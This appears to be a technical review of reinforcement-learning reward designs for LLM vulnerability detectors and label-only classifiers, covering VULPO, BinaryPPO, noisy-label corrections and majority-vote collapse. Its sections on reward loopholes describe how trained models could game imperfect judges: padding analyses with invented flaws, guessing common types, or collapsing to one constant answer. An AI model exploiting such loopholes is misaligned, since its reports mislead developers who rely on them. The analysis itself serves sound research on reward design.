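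The flaw-type reward caused the collapse described earlier, which Li and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of naming a type. If every flag on repaired code counts as an error, the same rule applies as for span-F1 in hallucination detection: flagging raises the expected reward only when the probability s that a sample is vulnerable exceeds 1 / (1 + a). Here a is the share of the model's flags on vulnerable code that name the right type. For the untrained Qwen3-4B, a was 16/138, so the model would need to be about 90% sure that a sample was vulnerable. It can rarely be that sure when the vulnerable and repaired versions are almost identical.

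But the untrained model named the right cause about as rarely as the right type, and the cause reward did not collapse, so difficulty alone cannot explain the difference. A likely reason is that the judge accepts some flags on repaired code. In their evaluation, Li and colleagues count an answer on repaired code as correct if it reports a flaw other than the repaired one, because nobody knows whether the code has other flaws. If the cause reward follows the same rule, a flag on repaired code is penalized only when it names the repaired flaw. A model that names that flaw equally often in both versions of the code then gets more reward by flagging whenever s exceeds 50%.

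The specification reward divides its points between the flaw type (r₁), the location (r₂) and the reasoning (r₃):

R = 0.4r₁ + 0.2r₂ + 0.4r₃.

The type score is +1 or −1. The other two scores can each be 0, 0.5 or 1, and count only if the type is right. A wrong type scores −0.4, a right type with nothing else scores 0.4, and a complete answer scores 1. Unlike Meta's equally weighted rubric reward, this formula never gives a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one.

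This reward also starts to penalize lucky guesses as the model improves. If six rollouts in a group name only the right type and two give a complete answer, the six each get an advantage of −0.58 and the two each get +1.73. A reward for the type alone would give all eight the same score.

### Drifts in both directions

Earlier work in this field also used the label reward. In *Improving LLM Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Simoni, Fontana and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama models and a Qwen model with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Before training, such models reported some types of flaw too often and missed others. About 5% of the functions in the main training dataset were vulnerable (18,945, against 330,492 others), so the researchers balanced the two classes. They also left out standardization. Their reward combined format, correctness and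 reasoning, and they changed the weights during training to discourage reward hacking.

Simoni and colleagues report that their method gave better accuracy and reasoning than SFT. Li and colleagues, who describe its reward as mainly a label reward, rebuilt the method on Qwen3-4B and got worse results than with SFT. The two findings are compatible because Simoni and colleagues scored the yes-or-no label, while Li and colleagues scored the stated cause. The reconstruction may also differ from the original, because the trained models were not public.

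The main measure in both studies by Li and colleagues is the share of pairs in which the model finds the flaw in the vulnerable version and does not report it in the repaired one. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero. The published breakdown of the pairs also determines precision and recall, which the table gives alongside F1. Here a flag counts only if it identifies the recorded flaw:

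| Qwen3-4B version | Pairs right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 7.5% | 64% | 8.6% | 15.2 |
| SFT | 15.0% | 76% | 17.3% | 28.3 |
| GRPO, mainly label reward (reconstruction) | 11.5% | 81% | 12.9% | 22.2 |
| GRPO, specification reward | 21.1% | 72% | 26.0% | 38.3 |
| VULPO | 22.6% | 71% | 28.0% | 40.1 |

The specification reward brought the model close to its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which got 21.6% of pairs right. But the model missed about three quarters of the flaws, and it reported the old flaw in 10% of the repaired samples, up from 5% after SFT. If those rates held in ordinary code where 5% of samples were flawed, about one flag in eight would be right.

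The label-trained model has lower recall and higher precision than the SFT model, which looks like a drift towards answering "safe". The measure cannot confirm this, because a model that called every sample vulnerable but named the wrong flaw each time would have zero recall and no false alarms, just like a model that called every sample safe. Logging the yes-or-no answers would distinguish the two cases.

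Another label reward seems to have produced a drift towards "vulnerable". Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, needed a detector to score code written by other models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 37,000 examples with written reasoning, then trained it with GRPO on a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 otherwise. The prompt tells the detector which type of flaw to look for. Averaged over four benchmarks, its scores changed as follows:

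| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 64.3 | 62.9 | 62.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 59.4 | 81.2 | 67.9 |

Wu and colleagues interpret the higher recall and F1 as better generalization to unseen code. The drop in precision suggests that much of the change comes from flagging more samples, whether or not they are vulnerable. If half the test samples are vulnerable, the averages imply that false alarms rose from about 35% to 56% of the safe samples, while accuracy stayed at about 63% or 64%. A detector that always answered "vulnerable" would get an F1 of 66.7 on such data, only 1.2 points below the trained detector.

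The size of the problem varies between benchmarks. On PrimeVul, the detector's precision was 50.3% and its recall 80.7%, so with balanced classes it would have flagged safe code almost as often as vulnerable code. On R2Vul, which also supplied the data for GRPO, its precision was 72.7% and its recall 71.0%, so it had learned to tell the two apart. Recall was still 78.8% when the detector was not told which flaw to look for, so that hint did not cause the drift.

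A label reward favours neither constant answer on balanced data, so which one the model drifts toward must depend on something else, such as the starting model, an imbalance in the training samples, or chance.

### What the starting model contributes

The SFT stage affects how often GRPO has a correct explanation to reinforce. Li and colleagues tried two ways of producing the SFT examples. In one, DeepSeek-R1 analysed the code without help, up to eight times, and a judge kept only the correct analyses. In the other, DeepSeek-R1 saw the recorded flaw before explaining it.

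Models trained with SFT on the unaided analyses got three times as many pairs right as models trained on the other set. The latter invented database numbers and types of flaw that were not in the code, because their teacher had relied on information they did not have. Removing the reasoning from those examples raised the score by 37%, but it remained far below the score with unaided analyses. The guardrail in the previous section was trained on similar explanations, written with the label already known.

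GRPO did much worse without SFT, but too much SFT also hurt performance. Starting from a model with five passes of SFT instead of three lowered the final share of correct pairs by a relative 9.1%. The chance that at least one of eight attempts solved a pair fell sharply. Of the two models, only the one with three passes found the missing check in CVE-2024-46769. Aphale and Liu saw a similar loss of variety in programming.

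Selecting examples in advance worked for Meta but not for Li and colleagues, who removed the pairs that the SFT model got right in all eight attempts or in none. The share of correct pairs after GRPO was 16.0%, compared with 18.8% without this filtering. The training data was heavily skewed towards hard pairs, so most of the removed pairs were probably hard, and a model can begin to solve such pairs later in training.

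The filter also removes some groups that would be useful for training. It counts an attempt as right only if the model judges both versions correctly, but GRPO compares answers to each version separately. A model might find the flaw in some attempts and correctly judge the repaired version safe in others, but never do both in the same attempt. The filter would then discard the pair even though both groups contain useful differences in reward.

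### VULPO's extra weight on vulnerable code

*VULPO* keeps the 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 weights of the specification reward and adds a small penalty for bad formatting. It also gives more weight to vulnerable samples, to counter the tendency to answer "safe", and to samples that the model often gets wrong. Li and colleagues removed standardization and multiplied the centred advantages by both sample weights, so these weights affect the update.

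| Weights | Pairs right | At least one of eight attempts right | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 19.9% | 44.9% | 36.7 |
| Vulnerable samples | 20.6% | 47.2% | 38.5 |
| Difficult samples | 20.1% | 46.2% | 37.3 |
| Both | 22.6% | 53.9% | 40.1 |

The weights added 0.7 and 0.2 points to the share of correct pairs when used separately, too little to rely on with 985 test pairs. Together they added 2.7 points. They may reinforce each other, as Li and colleagues argue, but part of the difference could be variation between training runs. Standard GRPO with a similar reward had already reached 21.1% in *From SFT to RL*, so the improvement over that model is 1.5 points.

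The weight on vulnerable samples also needs tuning. The model tended not to report flaws when the weight was too small, and overall performance fell when it was too large.

Some flaws can be identified only from the surrounding code. In another Linux flaw, CVE-2025-21982, a function again uses a result that may be empty, but this possibility is visible only in the code of a helper function. Qwen3-4B consistently classified the function as safe when given the function alone, and found the flaw when the prompt included the helper's code. Without that code, a reward for naming the cause would mostly teach the model to guess.

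### How reliable are the judges?

A reward for the cause is only as good as the model that checks it. Li and colleagues manually verified the verdicts of three judges on 400 answers from Qwen3-4B, all about vulnerable code:

| Judge | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59 | 14.75% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 | 1.25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.25% |

An error rate of 15% is high for this task because correct answers were rare. The untrained model identified the recorded flaw in about 9% of vulnerable samples, or about 35 of 400, so a judge that rejected every answer would make only about 35 errors. GPT-4.1 mini accepted 59 wrong answers. Even if it also accepted every correct one, nearly two thirds of its positive rewards would go to wrong answers.

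Most of GPT-4.1 mini's mistakes as a judge were on answers that named the right type of flaw, or a similar one, but explained it wrongly. A model trained with this judge could therefore earn rewards by guessing common types, which the cause reward should prevent. Li and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge in training, so they measured a weak judge's verdicts but not how much it would harm training.

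The manual check is also limited because it covers only answers from an untrained model, whereas reinforcement learning searches for answers that the judge accepts. Li and colleagues therefore had a second model, Qwen3.5-122B, score the trained detectors. For the specification reward, the share of correct pairs was 20.9% with the second model and 21.1% with the original judge. For VULPO, the shares were 22.3% and 22.6%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when two judges always agree, was 0.85 for the specification reward and 0.81 for VULPO.

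The improvement therefore does not depend on the quirks of one judge. But agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than agreement with security experts, because both models may accept the same kind of convincing mistake.

Training depends on the rubric as well as the judge. When Li and colleagues removed the scores for location and reasoning from VULPO's reward, training became unstable and gave the worst results. Restoring the location score helped somewhat, and restoring the reasoning score helped most.

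### Invented faults that cost nothing

VULPO's judge receives a checklist and the detector's analysis, and is instructed to ignore any unrelated flaws that the detector lists in vulnerable code. An analysis that names the real flaw and five imaginary ones can therefore earn as much reward as one that names only the real flaw. On repaired code, the detector can also list imaginary flaws without losing its points for the verdict, as long as it does not name the repaired flaw.

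Pairing vulnerable code with its repaired version limits how much a model can gain by always naming the same flaw. Suppose a model always answers "buffer overflow". It gets one version right in each pair, the vulnerable one if the recorded flaw is a buffer overflow and the repaired one otherwise. Half its verdicts are therefore right, the same as if it always answered "safe".

Extra weight on vulnerable samples upsets this balance. A model that lists every common type of flaw would usually get the vulnerable version right and the repaired version wrong, so it would receive more reward for its verdicts than a model that always answers "safe". A developer would have to investigate every item on the list, even though the reward does not count the false ones. Counting the flaws listed in each analysis would show whether training encourages such lists.

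Models that grade mathematical proofs have a similar weakness. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a grader that can give a flawed proof the right score while pointing to faults that do not exist. DeepSeek added a second check on whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. For vulnerability detection, this check would require a judge that reads the code, including the surrounding functions, because a checklist of the known flaw does not show whether the other reported flaws exist.

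## Offline PPO on imbalanced and noisy labels

In *BinaryPPO*, Pandey and Jin (2026) use a variant of PPO to train a classifier on a fixed set of labelled examples. Unlike the vulnerability detectors, this classifier outputs only a label and has no reasoning to learn, which makes SFT on the correct labels the obvious method. Pandey and Jin argue that SFT often fails when labels are noisy, scarce or imbalanced, and they report accuracy gains of 40 to 60 percentage points with their method.

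### How BinaryPPO rewards a label

The model reads an input x and assigns a probability to each of the two labels. The training software samples one label, a, and computes the reward

r = κ × s × log π_old(a | x).

Here s is positive if the label is correct and negative if it is wrong, κ sets the scale, and π_old is the policy that sampled the label. The size of the reward therefore depends on the probability the model assigned to the label.

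BinaryPPO samples only one label per input, so it can't compute a baseline from a group of samples. Instead, it uses a value function V(x), as standard PPO does, and computes the advantage as r − V(x). It also doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, so it would preserve class weights if its reward had any.

The full loss has three more terms. One trains the value function, and another rewards entropy, which discourages the model from becoming certain too early. The third is the cross-entropy of the correct label, the same loss that SFT uses, so BinaryPPO is partly supervised fine-tuning.

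The printed signs are inconsistent. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so with κ = 1 a correct label with a probability of 80% receives a reward of −0.22, while a wrong label with a probability of 20% receives +1.61. Minimizing the printed loss would reverse this preference for wrong labels, but the cross-entropy term would then lower the probability of the correct label. The trained models reach high accuracy, so the experiments presumably used different signs.

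Even with the signs changed, a label given a probability of 100% earns 0 whether it is right or wrong, because log 1 is 0. A model that gives every post the same label with 100% probability therefore gets the same average reward as a perfect, fully confident classifier. Scoring constant policies before training would reveal this flaw.

### What the accuracy gains show

Pandey and Jin trained Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion on eight datasets of 200 to 25,000 examples. These cover causal reasoning, scientific claims, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, fact-checking, film reviews, content moderation and two collections of jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model break its safety rules. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with averages calculated from the published results:

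| Training | Qwen, film reviews | Qwen, JailbreakBench | Qwen, average of eight | Gemma, average of eight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 55.0 | 50.5 | 50.0 | 52.3 |
| SFT, 10 passes | 55.2 | 51.0 | 50.1 | 53.2 |
| PPO | 51.1 | 84.5 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
| BinaryPPO, 10 passes | 98.3 | 98.0 | 97.4 | 97.6 |

The SFT baseline seems not to have trained properly. Ten passes of SFT raised Qwen's average by only 0.1 points, and twenty passes did no better. Accuracy stayed near 50% even on JailbreakBench, which has only 200 examples. A working SFT run would have memorized some of those labels in ten passes.

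The test sets also seem to include the training examples. All the JailbreakBench accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, including 50.5% and 84.5%, which suggests a test set of 200 examples, the size of the whole dataset. The moderation accuracies are likewise consistent with testing on all 1,680 examples in the moderation dataset. Pandey and Jin say that they generally use the standard training and test splits, but if the models were trained on these same examples, the accuracies partly measure memorization.

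Results on other data were much weaker. Qwen scored 95% to 97% on CLadder, the causal reasoning dataset, but exactly 50% on newly generated questions of the same kind. Gemma scored 87.5% on the new questions. When either model was trained on one of two safety datasets (JailbreakBench or OpenAI's moderation set) and tested on the other, accuracy was between 53.5% and 62.3%.

It is also unclear how much the reward contributed. Pandey and Jin report no run without the cross-entropy term, so that term could account for much of the gain. They describe one comparison run as using balanced class sampling without the BinaryPPO objective, though the heading above it says instead that balanced sampling was removed. That run averaged about 82% for Qwen and 91% for Gemma. If the description is right, most of the improvement over the untrained models did not need the new objective.

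In another comparison, Qwen's accuracy on film reviews fell to 7.7% when the entropy term was removed. The paper calls this a near-collapse, but reversing every answer would have given 92.3%, so the model had learned to tell the reviews apart but had swapped the labels. The entropy term treats both labels alike, so it cannot teach a model which one is correct. Something else, perhaps the sign of the reward, must have caused the reversal.

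The experiments do not test the claim that BinaryPPO handles noise and imbalance better, because none of them adds wrong labels or varies the share of positives.

### Would a constant policy show?

Pandey and Jin report accuracy, AUROC and a similar measure based on precision and recall at every threshold, but not recall for each class. A model could have a high AUROC and still give every example the same label at the chosen threshold. This is unlikely for the final BinaryPPO models, since a constant policy could reach 98% accuracy only if 98% of the examples had the same label.

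The PPO baseline's scores are more suspicious. On the fact-checking dataset, both Qwen and Gemma scored 39.97%. Two different models are unlikely to get exactly 3,997 of 10,000 examples right unless both gave the same single label to every claim. Gemma also scored exactly 50.00% on the film reviews. Recall for each class would show whether the models used only one label.

After BinaryPPO training, a similar pattern appears on ToxiGen, a toxicity benchmark the models had not trained on. Five of the eight Gemma models scored exactly 0.4319, and one Qwen model scored 0.5681. The two scores add up to 1, as they would if the Gemma models always gave one answer and the Qwen model always gave the other. Gemma may have answered this way before training, so the reward did not necessarily cause the pattern.

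### Exact gradients without sampling

Even in a well-run comparison, sampling would still need a justification for a classifier that outputs only a label, because the average reward over two labels is a sum of two terms that can be computed directly. Sampling is necessary when the model writes reasoning first, since the reward can't be summed over every possible explanation.

Let p be the probability of the correct label and θ its logit. If a correct label earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is p. Its gradient with respect to θ is p(1 − p). SFT maximizes log p, whose gradient is 1 − p.

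For the confidence-weighted reward, the two labels' rewards differ by log p + log(1 − p), apart from the sign and κ. Assuming the sign that favours correct labels and a scale of 1, the average update to θ is

p(1 − p) × |log(p(1 − p))|.

| Probability of the correct label | Expected accuracy | Confidence-weighted reward | Cross-entropy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.046 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
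| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.046 | 0.01 |

When the model gives the correct label a probability of only 1%, the gradient on that label's logit is 100 times as large with cross-entropy as with expected accuracy. The confidence weight multiplies the expected-accuracy gradient by 4.6, which still leaves the cross-entropy gradient about 22 times as large. If training adjusted only this logit, in small steps, raising the probability from 1% to 50% would take about 19 times as many steps with expected accuracy as with cross-entropy, and about six times as many with the confidence weight. Sampling makes the updates noisier, since the model would draw the correct label only once in 100 attempts on average.

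The confidence weight also encourages extreme probabilities, because it has a large effect on examples that the model already gets right. At p = 0.99, the gradient is 4.6 times as large as with cross-entropy. If the model cannot tell a set of posts apart, this reward makes it certain of the set's majority label, much as standardization does in GRPO. If 5% of those posts were violations, the model would learn to answer "no violation" every time. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so it would train the model to give "violation" a probability of 5%.

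Class-weighted SFT deals with imbalance more directly. It multiplies the cross-entropy of each violation by a weight, say 30. An uninformative model then settles at

0.05 × 30 / (0.05 × 30 + 0.95) = 61%.

The model would still label every post a violation at a 50% threshold, but its probability would not be close to 1, so its predictions could change quickly if it later learned a useful feature. The operator can also recover the unweighted probability by dividing the predicted odds by 30. A confidence weight cannot replace a class weight, because it depends only on the model's own probabilities and treats both classes alike.

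Slow correction can be useful when some labels are wrong. If the model is 99% sure that a post is harmless and an annotator has mistakenly labelled it a violation, cross-entropy produces a large gradient towards the wrong label, while expected accuracy produces almost none. This is the best argument for an accuracy reward in a label-only classifier, although a team can maximize expected accuracy directly, without sampling or a value function. The drawback is that correct labels also have little effect when the model is confidently wrong.

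### Labels that lean one way

An accuracy reward protects less against labelling mistakes when they favour one class. Suppose annotators miss 40% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of harmless posts. Among 1,000 posts with 50 violations, they would label about 20 violations harmless and flag about 10 harmless posts, so only about 3% of the labels would be wrong.

A wrong label swaps the rewards for right and wrong answers, so it reverses the update for that post. With 40% of violations and 1% of harmless posts mislabeled, violations provide on average 20% of their proper update (1 − 2 × 0.4), while harmless posts provide 98%. Among posts the model cannot tell apart, at least 83% must be violations before more than half are labeled "violation". A model trained to maximize expected accuracy on these labels would therefore not flag a group in which 80% of the posts are violations.

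SFT also learns from the biased labels, but its output is easier to correct. It would give a set made up entirely of violations a probability of 60%, the share that annotators labelled correctly. An operator who knows the two error rates can lower the threshold from 50% to about 31%, the probability SFT would give a set in which half the examples are violations.

For reinforcement learning, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, correct the reward itself. They studied programs that check answers to mathematics problems. Let ρ₀ be the probability that a wrong answer gets a reward and ρ₁ the probability that a correct answer gets none. If R is the observed reward, 0 or 1, the corrected reward is

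(R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, backward correction changes an observed reward of 1 to 1.29 and an observed reward of 0 to −0.14. The corrected reward averages 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correction requires both error rates, and it magnifies noise when their sum is close to 1.

A second method, the forward correction, needs only ρ₁. It multiplies ∇ log π by ρ₁ for a rewarded answer and by ρ₁ − 1 for an unrewarded one, here +0.2 and −0.8. These weights average 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training lowers the probability of wrong answers without directly changing that of correct ones.

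In a two-label classifier, the error rates depend on the answer. Under the annotators described above, "violation" has ρ₀ = 0.01 and ρ₁ = 0.4, and "no violation" has the same rates the other way round. The backward correction gives:

| Annotator's label | Reward for answering "violation" | Reward for answering "no violation" | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violation | +1.68 | −0.68 | 2.36 |
| No violation | −0.02 | +1.02 | 1.03 |

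A post labelled "violation" therefore counts about 2.3 times as much as a post labelled harmless. The noise correction now acts as a class weight, and standard GRPO would cancel it for the same reason that it cancels misclassification costs. Cai and colleagues make the same point about their correction. They use the corrected values directly, with only a fixed or slowly changing scale, instead of standardizing within groups.

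They tested four models on six collections of mathematics problems. In one test, a second model rechecked some answers a rule-based checker had rejected, which gave a running estimate of ρ₁. The forward correction then averaged 1.4 to 2.4 points more than training on the checker's uncorrected rewards. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 41.1% to 43.1%.

The corrections helped much more when the artificial noise depended on the answer's format. The checker rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Training on the uncorrected rewards lowered a small Qwen model's average from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2%, and with the forward correction to 31.9%, although both corrections assume constant error rates.

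The theory does not fully explain these gains. If the error rates are the same for every answer, the uncorrected reward already produces updates in the right direction on average, only smaller. The improvement must then come from practical details, such as finite groups, clipping or the removal of standardization. The main comparisons do not include uncorrected rewards without standardization, so they cannot separate the effect of the correction from that of removing standardization.

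### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

The difference between random and systematic errors may explain why 3% of wrong labels can do so much damage when a model can often learn from far noisier data. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured this difference in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, again in mathematics. They took answers from an untrained Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, changed some of the rewards, and estimated the cosine between the average update from the changed rewards and the average update from the correct ones. The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

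| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by response length |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error. The length rule removed the reward from the longest correct answers and gave it to the shortest wrong ones. Randomly flipping 30% of rewards left the update's direction intact, but flipping about as many by this rule turned the update slightly away from the correct direction.

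A training step adds up the updates from many problems. Random errors point in different directions, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of problems. Errors that follow one rule point the same way, so their sum grows as fast as the useful signal, and larger batches do not shrink them relative to it.

Wilson and colleagues prove that when GRPO subtracts the group mean without standardizing, randomly flipping rewards at a rate ε multiplies the average update by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of rewards flipped, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 40% of its usual size, so the remaining noise matters more. They measured updates at a single point and did not train a model on the flipped rewards, so the table does not show how accurate such a model would become.

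The formula also applies to a classifier trained with wrong labels. In this experiment each answer's reward could flip separately, but a wrong label on a post reverses the rewards of the whole group, so sampling more rollouts for that post does not help. The errors cancel only across different posts, and only if annotators make them equally often in both classes. If annotators mostly err by missing violations, the errors are systematic and the combined update leans towards "no violation", even though few labels are wrong.

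### Majority votes as labels

Wilson and colleagues found that, on five Qwen and Llama models, rewarding agreement with the group's majority answer gave almost the same average update as rewarding correct answers, with estimated cosines between 0.997 and 1.013. The wrong majorities were mostly specific to individual problems, so their effects cancelled out in the average.

This seems to conflict with the theorem in *Don't Peek at the Answer* that the same reward can lead a model to give one answer for every input. The proof starts with a group of mixed answers, where the majority answer always gets a positive advantage, whether or not it is correct. The model has a bias for each possible answer, shared across all inputs. Reinforcing an answer on one input therefore makes it more likely on every other input, where it can then win more votes. When nearly every rollout gives the same answer,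 any different answer gets a negative advantage, which pushes the model back towards the shared one. Updates stop once every rollout gives that answer.

The argument applies only if one answer wins more often than the others, so that its bias rises overall, and if the penalty for drifting from the reference model does not outweigh the reward. The proof also keeps the rest of the model fixed while the bias changes, although in real training the rest could learn to separate the inputs. Even under these conditions, the theorem does not imply that every run will collapse.

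The experiments trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems, and some runs collapsed. Accuracy under majority voting first rose and then fell sharply as the models converged on one answer across whole batches. A 14-billion-parameter model avoided the immediate collapse but still got worse late in training.

The two findings are compatible because they cover different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues compared the updates over the first 20 steps, whereas the runs in *Don't Peek at the Answer* went through the same problems at least six times. Even in the short runs, errors from successive steps partly added up instead of cancelling out. After 20 steps, the most common answer was correct on 77.2% of 500 test problems with majority-vote training and 84.5% with correct rewards, up from 74.7% before training.

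Neither study tested a two-label classifier, where the risk is probably greater. In mathematics, different problems usually have different answers, so no single answer wins the vote on many problems at first. With two labels, one must win on at least half the posts (ignoring ties), and when violations are rare, "no violation" wins on most posts even if the votes are accurate. The shared bias toward "no violation" therefore rises from the first step. Errors are also less likely to cancel, because a model that misses violations makes the same mistake on many posts.

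An uninformative model trained on majority votes can drift towards either label, depending only on its starting preference. If it starts by answering "violation" 60% of the time, that label wins most of the votes, and training pushes the model towards flagging everything, even if only 5% of posts are violations. If the labels were correct, the base rate would determine the direction of the drift instead.

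*Don't Peek at the Answer* prevents the collapse by training only on the reasoning before the final answer. Together with a softer reward and extra comparisons between answers, this raised the average score of a small Qwen3 model across nine benchmarks from 32.6% with majority voting to 35.2%, close to the 35.6% from training on correct answers. Training was also stable when the answer tokens had a quarter of their usual weight, but the model collapsed quickly at three quarters.

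The method cannot help a classifier that outputs only a label, because removing the label would leave nothing to train on. It may also give less protection to a moderation model that reasons first. Liu and colleagues found that the reasoning usually stated the conclusion before the label, so the model could still learn the same shortcut from training on the reasoning.
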